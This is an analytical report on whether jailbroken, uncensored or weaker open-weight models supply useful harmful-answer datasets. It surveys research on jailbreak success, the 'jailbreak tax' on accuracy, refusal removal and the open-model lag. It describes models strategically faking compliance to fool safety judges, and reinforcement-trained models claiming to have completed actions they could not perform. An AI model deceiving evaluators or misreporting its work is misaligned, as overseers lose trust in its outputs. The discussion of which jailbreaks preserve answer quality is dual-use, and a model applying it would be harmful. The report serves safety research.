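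Yin and colleagues studied two of those four models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. To compare each model's activations on plain and jailbroken versions of the same request, they started with about 10,000 attack samples produced with several published methods. They kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and the jailbroken version succeeded, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. If each model faced all the samples, the rates are 3.8% and 1.8%, which the researchers summarize as roughly 2–3%.

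These rates do not measure how many useful harmful answers a collector would get. The filter removed requests that the model would have answered anyway, and the researchers matched each harmful request to one successful attack, so further successes on the same request may not have counted. A collector would want both kinds of answer, so the counts may understate compliance. But the researchers do not report checking whether the answers were useful, so some of the 378 and 176 successes may be worthless.

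The counts still show that small models can be hard to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that safety training is the reason. The Llama 2 models tend to over-refuse, sometimes rejecting harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A collector who assumed that any small model would be easy to jailbreak could choose a source that is both weak and hard to jailbreak.

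### Models that fake compliance

Developers usually want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but no response to a harmful request can be all three. Complying is harmful, refusing is unhelpful, and pretending to comply while giving a deliberately flawed answer is dishonest. The last of these, called strategic dishonesty, lowers u without lowering the measured compliance rate.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models this three-way choice explicitly. Each model received a harmful request, a description of the three options and an example of each. It reasoned in writing, stated which value it would sacrifice and then answered. The researchers could use the stated choice to tell deliberate fakes from answers that were poor because the model lacked the knowledge.

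Many models preferred to fake an answer, but the pattern was erratic. Faking became more common in newer and larger Gemini models. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 tended to fake answers while Grok 3 did not, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Across 41 models, the correlation between faking and general capability was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.21, p = 0.18). Reasoning before answering had no significant effect, and faking showed no relationship with models' general tendency to lie. Comparing versions of the same models at different stages of training did not reveal a clear cause either.

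Because the researchers offered faking as an option, these rates don't measure how often models fake under ordinary jailbreaks. Some evidence suggests that models also fake without being offered the option. *Strategic Dishonesty* cites tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in which a model appeared to comply but gave a safe answer, and a separate study in which Claude 3 Opus sometimes chose to pretend. These observations are scattered, so the share of fake answers in a typical collection is still unknown.

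A second experiment measured how well models can fake harmful answers, regardless of whether they tend to. The researchers told each model to write an answer that looked harmful but was deliberately flawed. They removed refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight judges, including StrongREJECT and Chan and colleagues' measure of actionability and informativeness. Every judge accepted some fakes as harmful. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled all eight judges. The original LlamaGuard classifier did best, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it often misses harmful answers in general.

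Fakes can be hard for people to recognize too. In one answer, the open-weight model QwQ-32B listed chemicals and described how to make them, but two of the chemicals do not exist. A reader without training in chemistry would probably miss this.

### Detecting fakes from inside the model

Judges that read only the answer failed, so the researchers tried probes like the one in Anthropic's filter. They told a model to present true facts either honestly or dishonestly, recorded its activations in each case, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two cases apart. For a new answer, they averaged the classifier's scores over all the answer's tokens, including the model's written reasoning.

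They checked whether the probes worked with school math problems that had known solutions, rewritten so that the subject sounded harmful. Each model first solved harmless versions, which showed what it could do, and then received the harmful-sounding versions with an instruction to fake its answers. If it failed a problem it had solved before, the researchers counted the failure as deliberate.

The probes' F1 scores combine the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and reach 100% only when both shares do. The probes scored 96.0% on QwQ-32B, 80.4% on Nemotron-32B and 73.3% on Qwen3-32B. They mostly failed on small models, scoring 14.3% on Qwen3-8B and 8.0% on Qwen3-4B.

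On the three larger models, the probes also flagged more than 99% of faked answers to harmful requests, compared with under 5% of ordinary answers to harmless ones. A probe that merely detected harmful topics could produce the same result, but two other experiments make that explanation unlikely. When the researchers pushed QwQ-32B's activations along the direction the probe had learned, they could reduce its deliberate errors on the mathematics problems to 5% or raise them to 96%. When they attacked Qwen3-32B until it complied with harmful requests, the probe classified the compliant answers as honest.

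A probe needs access to the model's activations, and people who use a closed model through a company's service don't have it. The researchers could therefore test only open models, and they note that checking closed ones would require the developers' cooperation. Someone who collects answers from a closed model has to judge them by their text, and all eight judges failed at this.

### Effects on a collected dataset

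Ordinary filtering can raise the proportion of fakes in a dataset. The invented resistant model in the first table gave 40 compliant answers, of which 16 were useless. Suppose 10 of those are convincing fakes and the other six are vague. A judge that removes only the vague answers leaves 34, and the share of fakes rises from 25% to 29%, even though the judge counts all 34 as harmful.

If a model fakes answers only when it recognizes a request as harmful, the fakes will probably cluster on the subjects it treats as most dangerous. Those may be the subjects for which the collector chose a capable source model. Spot checks on less dangerous subjects could then overstate the quality of the whole dataset.

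Faking can also disrupt the search for a jailbreak. The researchers ran an automated attack on Qwen3-32B twice, using 50 harmful requests, once with the model instructed to be safe and once with it instructed to fake. Against the faking model, the attack immediately produced answers that a standard judge scored as harmful, and refusals disappeared. The probe classified 96% of those answers as deceptive. A collector relying on the judge would have concluded that the attack worked and might have used it for the whole dataset. The researchers describe faking as a possible defence but advise against training models to do it, because the dishonesty could spread to other situations.

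## Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

The second premise, that jailbreaking damages a model's answers, is hard to test on harmful requests. If a jailbroken model gives a vague answer about money laundering, it may still be partly unwilling to help, or the jailbreak may have made it less capable. Harmful requests also rarely have a known correct answer. Researchers have therefore built experiments in which willingness can't affect the result, or in which the questions are harmless and have an answer key.

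### Tests that remove willingness

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports two such experiments from 2024. In the first, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, an uncensored model. Dolphin complies without a jailbreak, so any difference in its StrongREJECT scores must come from the jailbreak's effect on its ability. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse.

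The researchers then compared these results with how often each jailbreak got past refusals in three safety-trained models. Jailbreaks that overcame more refusals tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's exam results. They concluded that jailbreaks generally harm a model's capabilities, for example by making its answers less coherent, factual or detailed.

The two experiments partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Dolphin answered harmful requests, but the StrongREJECT score does not measure whether an answer is correct. Answers to the exam can be marked right or wrong, but its questions are harmless and there are only 171 of them. With accuracy around 80%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a small drop in accuracy under any single jailbreak could easily be due to chance.

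A bigger problem is that the researchers measured willingness by searching for refusal phrases, a method that counts gibberish as compliance. A jailbreak that made a model produce nonsense would therefore score high on willingness and low on ability. Some of the trend probably comes from jailbreaks like that, so it is weak evidence that the jailbreaks that extract the best harmful answers also reduce ability the most.

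When the researchers tried the 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o with the harmful requests, only two averaged more than 0.5 out of 1, and the best averaged 0.74. The most effective ones used a second language model to rewrite the request or argue for it. If an attacker tried every jailbreak on every request and kept the best-scoring answer each time, the average would rise to 0.95. This method would suit someone collecting training data, but the same judge both picked and scored the answers, so the 0.95 average includes some answers it overrated.

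### The jailbreak tax

*The Jailbreak Tax* measures how much jailbreaks worsen a model's answers. The researchers made models refuse harmless questions, jailbroke them, and checked the answers, using 1,000 biology questions and 1,000 school math problems. To make the models refuse, they instructed some not to answer questions on the topic and fine-tuned others on examples of refusals. They could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded the math problems to sound harmful, for instance by replacing apples with bombs, and relied on the model's existing refusal training.

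Odd wording alone might make a problem harder, so the researchers also wrote versions about harmless but unusual things such as unicorns, and kept a problem only if the model solved its unicorn version. The models refused at high rates in most cases. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the math problems when instructed to and 95.5% after fine-tuning, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

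The researchers then applied eight jailbreaks of several broad types, including contrary instructions, fine-tuning, prompts full of example answers, translation, and rewriting by another model. They calculated four quantities:

JailSucc = Pr[A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

JailUtil = Pr[A(f, p) = y | A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

BaseUtil = Pr[f_base(p) = y]

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

Here p is a question, y is its correct answer, and A(f, p) is what the refusing model f gives under the jailbreak. ⊥ stands for a failure to answer. JailSucc is the share of questions that the jailbroken model answers, and JailUtil is the share of those answers that are correct. BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model, f_base, before the researchers taught it to refuse. The jailbreak tax, JTax, is the fraction of that accuracy lost under the jailbreak. JTax excludes refusals, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have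 a tax of zero.

The largest tax in the study was 92%, on math problems. For Llama 3.1 70B with instructions to refuse, it reached 91% on GSM8K, the set of school math problems. The original model solved 93.9% of them. Rearranging the last formula gives its accuracy under the jailbreak:

JailUtil = BaseUtil × (1 − JTax) = 93.9% × 0.09 ≈ 8.5%

The jailbroken model got only about one in twelve of its answers right, on problems it could normally solve almost without error.

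These wrong answers can look competent. One example in the paper rewords a problem about the difference between two workers' earnings as one about drug trafficking. The correct answer is 20 kilograms of cargo, but the jailbroken model wrote out a detailed solution that misapplied some of the pay raises and arrived at 7. A collector who judged such an answer by its detail and confidence would probably keep it.

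### Jailbreaks that cost little

Some jailbreaks barely reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy. Contrary instructions did not reduce it in either subject, while fine-tuning and prompts full of examples mostly preserved it. The large losses must therefore come from particular jailbreaks, because if teaching the model to refuse had destroyed its ability, no jailbreak could have restored it. The researchers also found that models taught to refuse one subject did about as well as before on others.

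Some of these methods would not help someone collecting data from a well-protected commercial model. Instructions that contradicted the safeguard worked because the safeguard was only an instruction. Fine-tuning requires access that a company may not give. Prompts full of examples need no special access, but they succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions when the safeguard was an instruction.

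A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Some jailbreaks that succeeded about equally often had very different effects on accuracy, so a collector can't find one that preserves accuracy just by counting refusals. For most jailbreaks, the loss was similarly high across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On the biology questions, the jailbreaks that succeeded most often on the largest model tended to reduce its accuracy the most.

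Jailbreaks did not consistently reduce accuracy more on harder problems. Under one rewriting attack, the 70-billion-parameter model lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest level of a competition math test, but it lost even more on school math. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost at most 26%, although the rewriting attacks got answers from it more than 99% of the time.

Automated rewriting thus worsened Llama's answers more than any other method, yet it was among the most effective in the StrongREJECT tests. A rewriter can easily drop a number or condition from a math problem, while a rewritten request for a phishing email is still roughly the same request. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the rewriting attacks that worsened answers most was instructed to preserve the question's core information. The StrongREJECT score also misses many mistakes, so rewriting may produce the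 kind of bad data that is hardest to filter out.

### Smaller losses in newer models

A May 2026 test of newer models found much smaller losses. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and the rest from published research. Nineteen disguised the request with a cipher or other encoding. The other nine used methods such as role-play and prompt injection, which plants misleading instructions in the input.

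The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used five multiple-choice tests of science, mostly biology. They ran every test with ten prompting strategies, such as asking for an explanation before the answer or ruling out the wrong options, and kept the best result. Their measure is

relative loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak / best accuracy without it)

The following results come from their published accuracies. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and CloningScenarios contains questions about planning DNA-cloning experiments. "Maximum thinking" means Opus 4.6 had the largest allowance for reasoning before it answered.

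| Model | Mean relative loss, five tests | GPQA Diamond, normal and jailbroken | CloningScenarios, normal and jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 64.6%, 39.1% | 57.6%, 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 70.2%, 51.4% | 63.6%, 44.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 74.2%, 56.6% | 66.7%, 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 83.3%, 68.5% | 75.8%, 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 85.9%, 70.9% | 75.8%, 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 97.0%, 73.2% |

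Most of the 7.7% loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking comes from CloningScenarios, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. Extra thinking raised its accuracy on CloningScenarios by about 21 percentage points normally and about 10 when jailbroken. The relative loss therefore grew, but the jailbroken answers still got better, which is what would matter to someone collecting them as training data.

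The stronger models lost less performance partly because they could decode the disguised questions. In GPQA transcripts from three models, Zhu and colleagues found that decoding a question successfully correlated strongly with answering it correctly (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher had a large effect only on Haiku 4.5 and generally reduced the other models' performance by less than 10%. About two thirds of the attacks used ciphers, so the averages depend heavily on which attacks were chosen.

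A model that can't read a question will probably answer a different one or produce nonsense. A collector can spot such failures more easily than a wrong quantity in an otherwise sensible answer, so some of the loss of quality in weak models may do little harm to a filtered dataset.

Collectors can also choose their jailbreak, so the accuracy loss from the best one available matters more to them than the average loss. The strongest attack in the study reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by just 2%. Most of the others rarely got past Anthropic's current filter, and those that often did reduced a model's accuracy by between about 10% and a third. The filter test counted any answer that wasn't blocked, whether or not it was useful.

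### Reasoning and longer tasks

The losses were larger on questions that require reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a test needs by measuring how much models' normal accuracy improved when they used the best prompting strategy instead of answering immediately. The improvement was about 1 percentage point on a biology test of mostly factual recall and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. On average across the models, jailbreaking reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the biology test and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

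For the three most capable models, ranking the tests by this difference gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern, perhaps because it often failed before it could start reasoning. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because there are only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

Jailbreaks that added more text to the request tended to worsen the answers more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The relationship held separately for attacks with and without ciphers. The researchers suggest that a complicated jailbreak leaves the model less capacity to reason about the question, and that small mistakes then build up, but they did not test this explanation. They cite an earlier study in which models translated a cipher accurately but struggled to reason when they had to write their reasoning in it.

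Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long procedure. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 97%. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right falls from about 90% to 74%, a relative loss of about 18%, compared with 2% for a single step. A test of single facts could therefore show little loss in quality even when the jailbreak makes long instructions substantially less reliable.

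Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance more when models work as agents, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks under nine jailbreaks, with 30 tasks per jailbreak. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40.0% in relative terms. The loss ranged from 1.7% for one cipher to 75.6% for an attack that did not use a cipher. The same model had lost about 8% to 15% when it only answered questions.

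The 40% figure is less solid than the results on single questions. The researchers wanted the agent to do all its work in cipher so that an outside monitor could not recognize what it was doing, but the agent complied only partly. They also adapted attacks designed for single questions, and say that a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability. *The Jailbreak Tax* cites an earlier study of agents, AgentHarm, which found little loss of ability but tested only one jailbreak.

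Such adaptation can be quick. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic reported that UK government testers extended a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 from single exchanges to agentic work within days. This does not show how good the agent's work was.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Jailbreak Tax* found that larger models lost as much performance as smaller ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost far less. A likely reason is that they tested different ranges of capability. The largest Llama model normally answered 82.8% of its biology questions correctly, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model, scored 82.2% on questions from the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two studies prompted their models differently. Still, the range Zhu and colleagues tested seems to begin near where the older study's range ended, and the loss may shrink only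 above that level.

The attacks differed too. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings, and did not test attacks in which a second model rewrites the question, the type that caused the largest losses in the earlier study. No published comparison here applies the same attacks to both generations of models, so these results don't establish that the jailbreak tax fell from 91% to 7.7% in a year. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a smaller loss than Llama under rewriting, which suggests that the model matters as well, but the two models answered different problems.

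Another difference is how the studies treat refusals. Suppose a model normally answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Under a jailbreak it refuses 20 and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is still 90%, so the jailbreak tax is zero. Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over all the questions, which would give 72% and a relative loss of 20%. For the same prompts and questions, the two measures are related by

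relative loss = 1 − JailSucc × (1 − JTax)

Counting refusals as errors can only make the loss look larger. This difference therefore can't explain why the newer study found smaller losses.

Keeping the best of ten prompting strategies has the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues estimate that using one fixed strategy would have understated jailbroken accuracy by several percentage points for most attacks. This difference is much too small to explain the gap between the studies, particularly because Zhu and colleagues also used the best strategy for the models without a jailbreak. They chose the best strategy using the answer key, which a collector of harmful answers would not have. A collector could still compare strategies on harmless questions and hope that the best one also worked on harmful questions.

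Multiple-choice scores also understate part of the loss, because a model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% right. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1% on GPQA Diamond, a relative loss of 39%, but it lost 64% of its advantage over random guessing. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the same adjustment raises the loss only from about 6% to 8%, so adjusting for guessing widens the gap between weak and strong models. Guessing also makes the 91% loss on school math less comparable with the multiple-choice results, since random guesses rarely solve a word problem.

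The differences in models and attacks probably matter most. The second premise is therefore not true in general, but it may still hold for a collector with a weak source model or a jailbreak that damages the answers.

### From harmless questions to harmful answers

The accuracy figures all come from questions that are harmless in substance. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses carry over to the harmful requests that jailbreaks are designed for. That assumption could be wrong if a model fakes compliance when it recognizes real danger, since it has no comparable reason to fake an answer to an ordinary biology question. A small loss of accuracy on harmless questions shows that a jailbroken model can still answer well, but it might deliberately answer harmful requests badly.

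Most of the questions also ask for a letter or a number, while a harmful-response dataset needs written explanations and procedures. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested written answers directly, though only with one model and one jailbreaking method. They were using a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for a version without safeguards, so they needed to know whether the jailbreak was lowering the quality of its answers. They gave the model 20 harmless chemistry tasks, once with the jailbreak and once with a very similar prompt that left out the jailbreaking context.

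On anchored comparison, the answers averaged 2.85 ± 0.04 out of 8 with the jailbreak and 2.75 ± 0.04 without it, so the jailbreak did not lower the scores and may have raised them slightly. This is useful evidence because the model had to write whole procedures. But anchored comparison misses about half of planted errors, so the jailbreak could have introduced some undetected mistakes.

*The Jailbreak Tax* suggests a better test, in which developers would give researchers access to versions of their models without refusal training. Researchers could then compare a jailbroken model with its unrestricted version on the same harmful tasks, in a field such as cybersecurity where they can check the results. The UK AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks preserve nearly all of a model's accuracy, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' findings. But a public test of this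 kind would show how far that result applies to other attacks and subjects.

### What the loss means for a collector

If a jailbreak destroys a fraction t of the answers' usefulness, the earlier formula for yield becomes

yield = c × u × (1 − t)

The hypothetical resistant model in the previous section had a yield of 48% after a jailbreak that worked on most requests, assuming t was zero. The measured losses give a rough idea of the yield when t is not zero, although accuracy on test questions is not the same as usefulness.

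| Loss applied | Yield of the resistant model | Useful share of its compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| 7.7% (Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking) | 44% | 55% |
| 33.1% (Haiku 4.5) | 32% | 40% |
| 91% (Llama 3.1 70B under the most costly attack) | 4% | 5% |

The willing but weak model in that example had a yield of 9.5%. The resistant model would do better unless the jailbreak destroyed about 80% of its usefulness. A smaller loss can still matter, because it lowers the share of good answers in the dataset.

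If a jailbreak removes a fraction t of a strong model's normal accuracy S, the jailbroken model is still more accurate than a willing model with accuracy W whenever S × (1 − t) is greater than W. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking easily meets this condition against some earlier models. Even its average accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks was higher than Sonnet 4.5's normal accuracy on all five tests. A collector who could jailbreak Opus 4.6 would therefore lose less accuracy from the jailbreak than from switching to Sonnet 4.5.

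The same reasoning matters to developers, who often prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues advise against assuming in a safety case for a frontier model that anyone who gets past the safeguards will receive degraded answers. They recommend that developers discount the danger only after testing the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. An average over 28 attacks offers little reassurance if a determined attacker needs only the working attack that degrades the answers least.

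## What weaker and uncensored models supply

Someone who can't get good answers from a well-protected model can turn to one that answers freely. The pessimistic argument depends on such a model being less capable and therefore giving worse answers. This was broadly true of the models that researchers used in 2023. It is much less true in late 2026, because the best models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best closed ones, and removing a model's refusals need not reduce its ability much.

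### Shadow Alignment and its older source model

Yang and colleagues built their 2023 dataset, *Shadow Alignment*, with two OpenAI models. GPT-4, the stronger and better protected model, wrote questions that it would refuse to answer, in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 11,692 questions. An older model, text-davinci-001, answered each one twice, which produced 23,384 question-answer pairs.

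The researchers chose text-davinci-001 because it readily answered sensitive questions. They didn't pay people to write the answers because they wanted to show that an attack could be cheap, and because they expected a language model's more predictable text to do less damage to the trained model's other abilities. None of these reasons concerned whether the answers were correct.

The researchers selected varied questions from the full collection for training sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 pairs. They read all the answers in the set of 100 to check that they were meaningful, and lightly corrected the grammar. Those 100 pairs were enough to remove the refusals of eight models from five organizations. The test questions came from three categories left out of the training sets, so the models can't have learned their answers from the dataset.

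Two annotators rated 100 examples from ten categories on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers concluded that the data was diverse and of high quality. These ratings can show that answers are relevant and readable, but two people probably lacked the expertise to check technical claims in ten different fields.

The older model's task was also fairly easy. More than a fifth of the questions were requests for legal, financial or health advice, which OpenAI restricted but a mediocre model can often give passably. Answers averaged between 145 and 196 words, depending on the category, which is too short for most technical procedures. *Shadow Alignment* is therefore good evidence that a weak model can supply data for removing refusals, but poor evidence that it can supply expert knowledge.

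Researchers in a 2024 study made a similar choice, using Mistral-7B because its safety alignment was weaker.

### What lower capability does to an answer

Weak and strong models are easiest to compare on harmless tasks, which neither has a reason to refuse. When Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their scoring methods on harmless chemical synthesis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 out of 8 under anchored comparison and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.8, so using the weaker model lowered the score by 1.8 points.

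Claude scored 2.0 points below the published procedures, which scored 4.6, so a dataset of its answers would also have fallen well short of expert work. The published procedures probably had some advantage, because a language model wrote each task to fit one of them. Both models date from 2024, and the gaps may differ for current models.

A weak model's answers can be vague, wrong in their details or badly ordered. A vague answer names the stages of a task but leaves out the quantities and conditions needed to carry them out. Vagueness is the easiest of these faults to notice, and a score that rewards specific answers, such as StrongREJECT, will usually penalize it.

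Wrong details are harder to catch because the answer looks complete. They also vary in importance. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that a temperature a few degrees from the ideal may make a synthesis only slightly less effective, while an unsuitable solvent can destroy the product. A judge that only counts errors would treat these two mistakes as equal, and weighing them properly requires knowledge of the chemistry.

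A procedure can fail even if every step is correct on its own, because the steps are in the wrong order. Kaunismaa and colleagues found physically implausible sequences even in answers that scored highly on the keyword rubric. A collector who checked each statement separately would miss this fault.

Filtering for detail therefore leaves a weak model's confident mistakes in the data, along with convincing fakes. It may even select for mistakes, because when a model lacks the correct value, its answer can pass the filter only with a made-up one.

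### What it costs to remove refusals

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals, so a person who wants a willing model is not limited to those that developers protected poorly. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that users have already published many such uncensored models. How much removing refusals weakens a model depends on the method used.

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making a model comply with harmful requests, using two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The methods were fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewarded harmful answers, and editing the weights directly without any training. All three brought the models close to the maximum score for harmful compliance.

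The researchers then gave every version five multiple-choice tests of school science and common sense. These are the averages of their published scores:

| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with refusals | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| Direct edit | 59.3% | 69.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful pairs | 56.5% | 50.6% |

The direct edit changed the average by less than one percentage point in either model. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's average by about three points and lowered Llama's by about the same amount. Fine-tuning on harmful pairs lowered Qwen's average by about three points and Llama's by 18. Random guessing would score about 35% on this mix of tests, so the fine-tuned Llama lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

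The most damaging of the three routes was the only one that uses a dataset of harmful responses. The other two need harmful requests but no answers to them. The quality of jailbroken answers may therefore not matter to someone who only wants an open-weight model to comply.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, reported that fine-tuning on their 100 pairs left models' ordinary abilities intact. The amount of training may explain the difference. Kabir and Tiganj measured their models at successive points in fine-tuning and found a trade-off between harmful compliance and capability, which reinforcement learning mostly avoided. But the two studies also used different models and answers, so the cause remains uncertain.

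Direct edits do limited damage to newer models' capabilities too. Young measured 42 edited models and found that average capability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Young mainly tested whether newer models resist such edits better than their predecessors. The newer release kept anywhere from 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one to 37 points more, depending on the model family and the type of edit. However, Young's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading open-weight models are far larger.

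Removing refusals does not make a model more capable either. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites a study in which edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded. In the yield formula, uncensoring raises the compliance rate *c*, while the useful share *u* still depends on what the original model could do.

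It can even lower *u*. Kabir and Tiganj found that their reinforcement-learning models claimed to have completed actions that were unavailable to them and invented information about things that do not exist. They call this "capability-blind compliance." Apparently, a model trained to accept every request also stops reporting when it can't fulfil one. Its inventions would be hard to filter out because they contain no refusals and may be detailed.

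When the researchers asked the same models to judge harmful requests, the models still rated them as clear policy violations, much as the original models did. An instruction to reflect on safety before answering cut the Qwen model's score for harmful compliance from 5.00 to 1.00, the lowest possible, and the Llama model's from 5.00 to 2.70. A model that complies but still recognizes danger could in principle fake its answers, although Kabir and Tiganj did not test for this.

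Developers may be able to produce such fakes on purpose. Young describes a proposed defence called decoy hardening, which makes a model give falsified answers to most hazardous requests once users remove its refusals. An uncensored model with this protection could perform well on every ordinary test and still be a bad source on the most dangerous subjects.

### How far open-weight models are behind

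Uncensoring preserves most of a model's ability, so the quality of uncensored models depends largely on how good open-weight models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they lag behind closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general capability.

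On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows by a day every day after its release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

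Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. But outsiders can't collect answers from those models.

Other estimates use different tests. *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate of the general lag. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla based its estimate on how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that models can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry compared models' cyber skills.

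| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Most capable since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open models in general | 4.4 months |
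| AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag behind closed models has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. But even with a constant lag, models that comply with harmful requests keep improving as closed models do. Text-davinci-001 was already outdated when Yang and colleagues used it, but someone making a comparable choice today could use a model that would have led the field three months earlier.

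Even a short lag can matter a lot on difficult work. AISI found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, about four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. Errors accumulate over long tasks, so weaker models should fall furthest behind on them.

The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 found a larger difference. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never achieved the full result on 41 particularly hard tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most cyber-capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. For tasks like these, a model about three months behind in general capability would have supplied no complete solutions.

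That advantage may not have lasted long. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhipu's next model is strong at building complete software exploits without human help. Anthropic, where the researchers work, had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. That gap is somewhat shorter than the six to seven months Barry estimates.

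GLM-5.3 is also weakly protected. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison. Epoch AI independently found the model highly capable. In its tests, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. This is unusually good evidence of usefulness, because it is clear whether an exploit works.

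Some open-weight models have safeguards. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models but appeared harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. These safeguards mainly matter when people use the model as its developer released it.

### Who can run the best open models

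Few people can run the best open-weight models on their own hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialized chips. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model scored 10 points higher than the best one that fits on a single server and 23 points higher than the best one that fits on a single chip.

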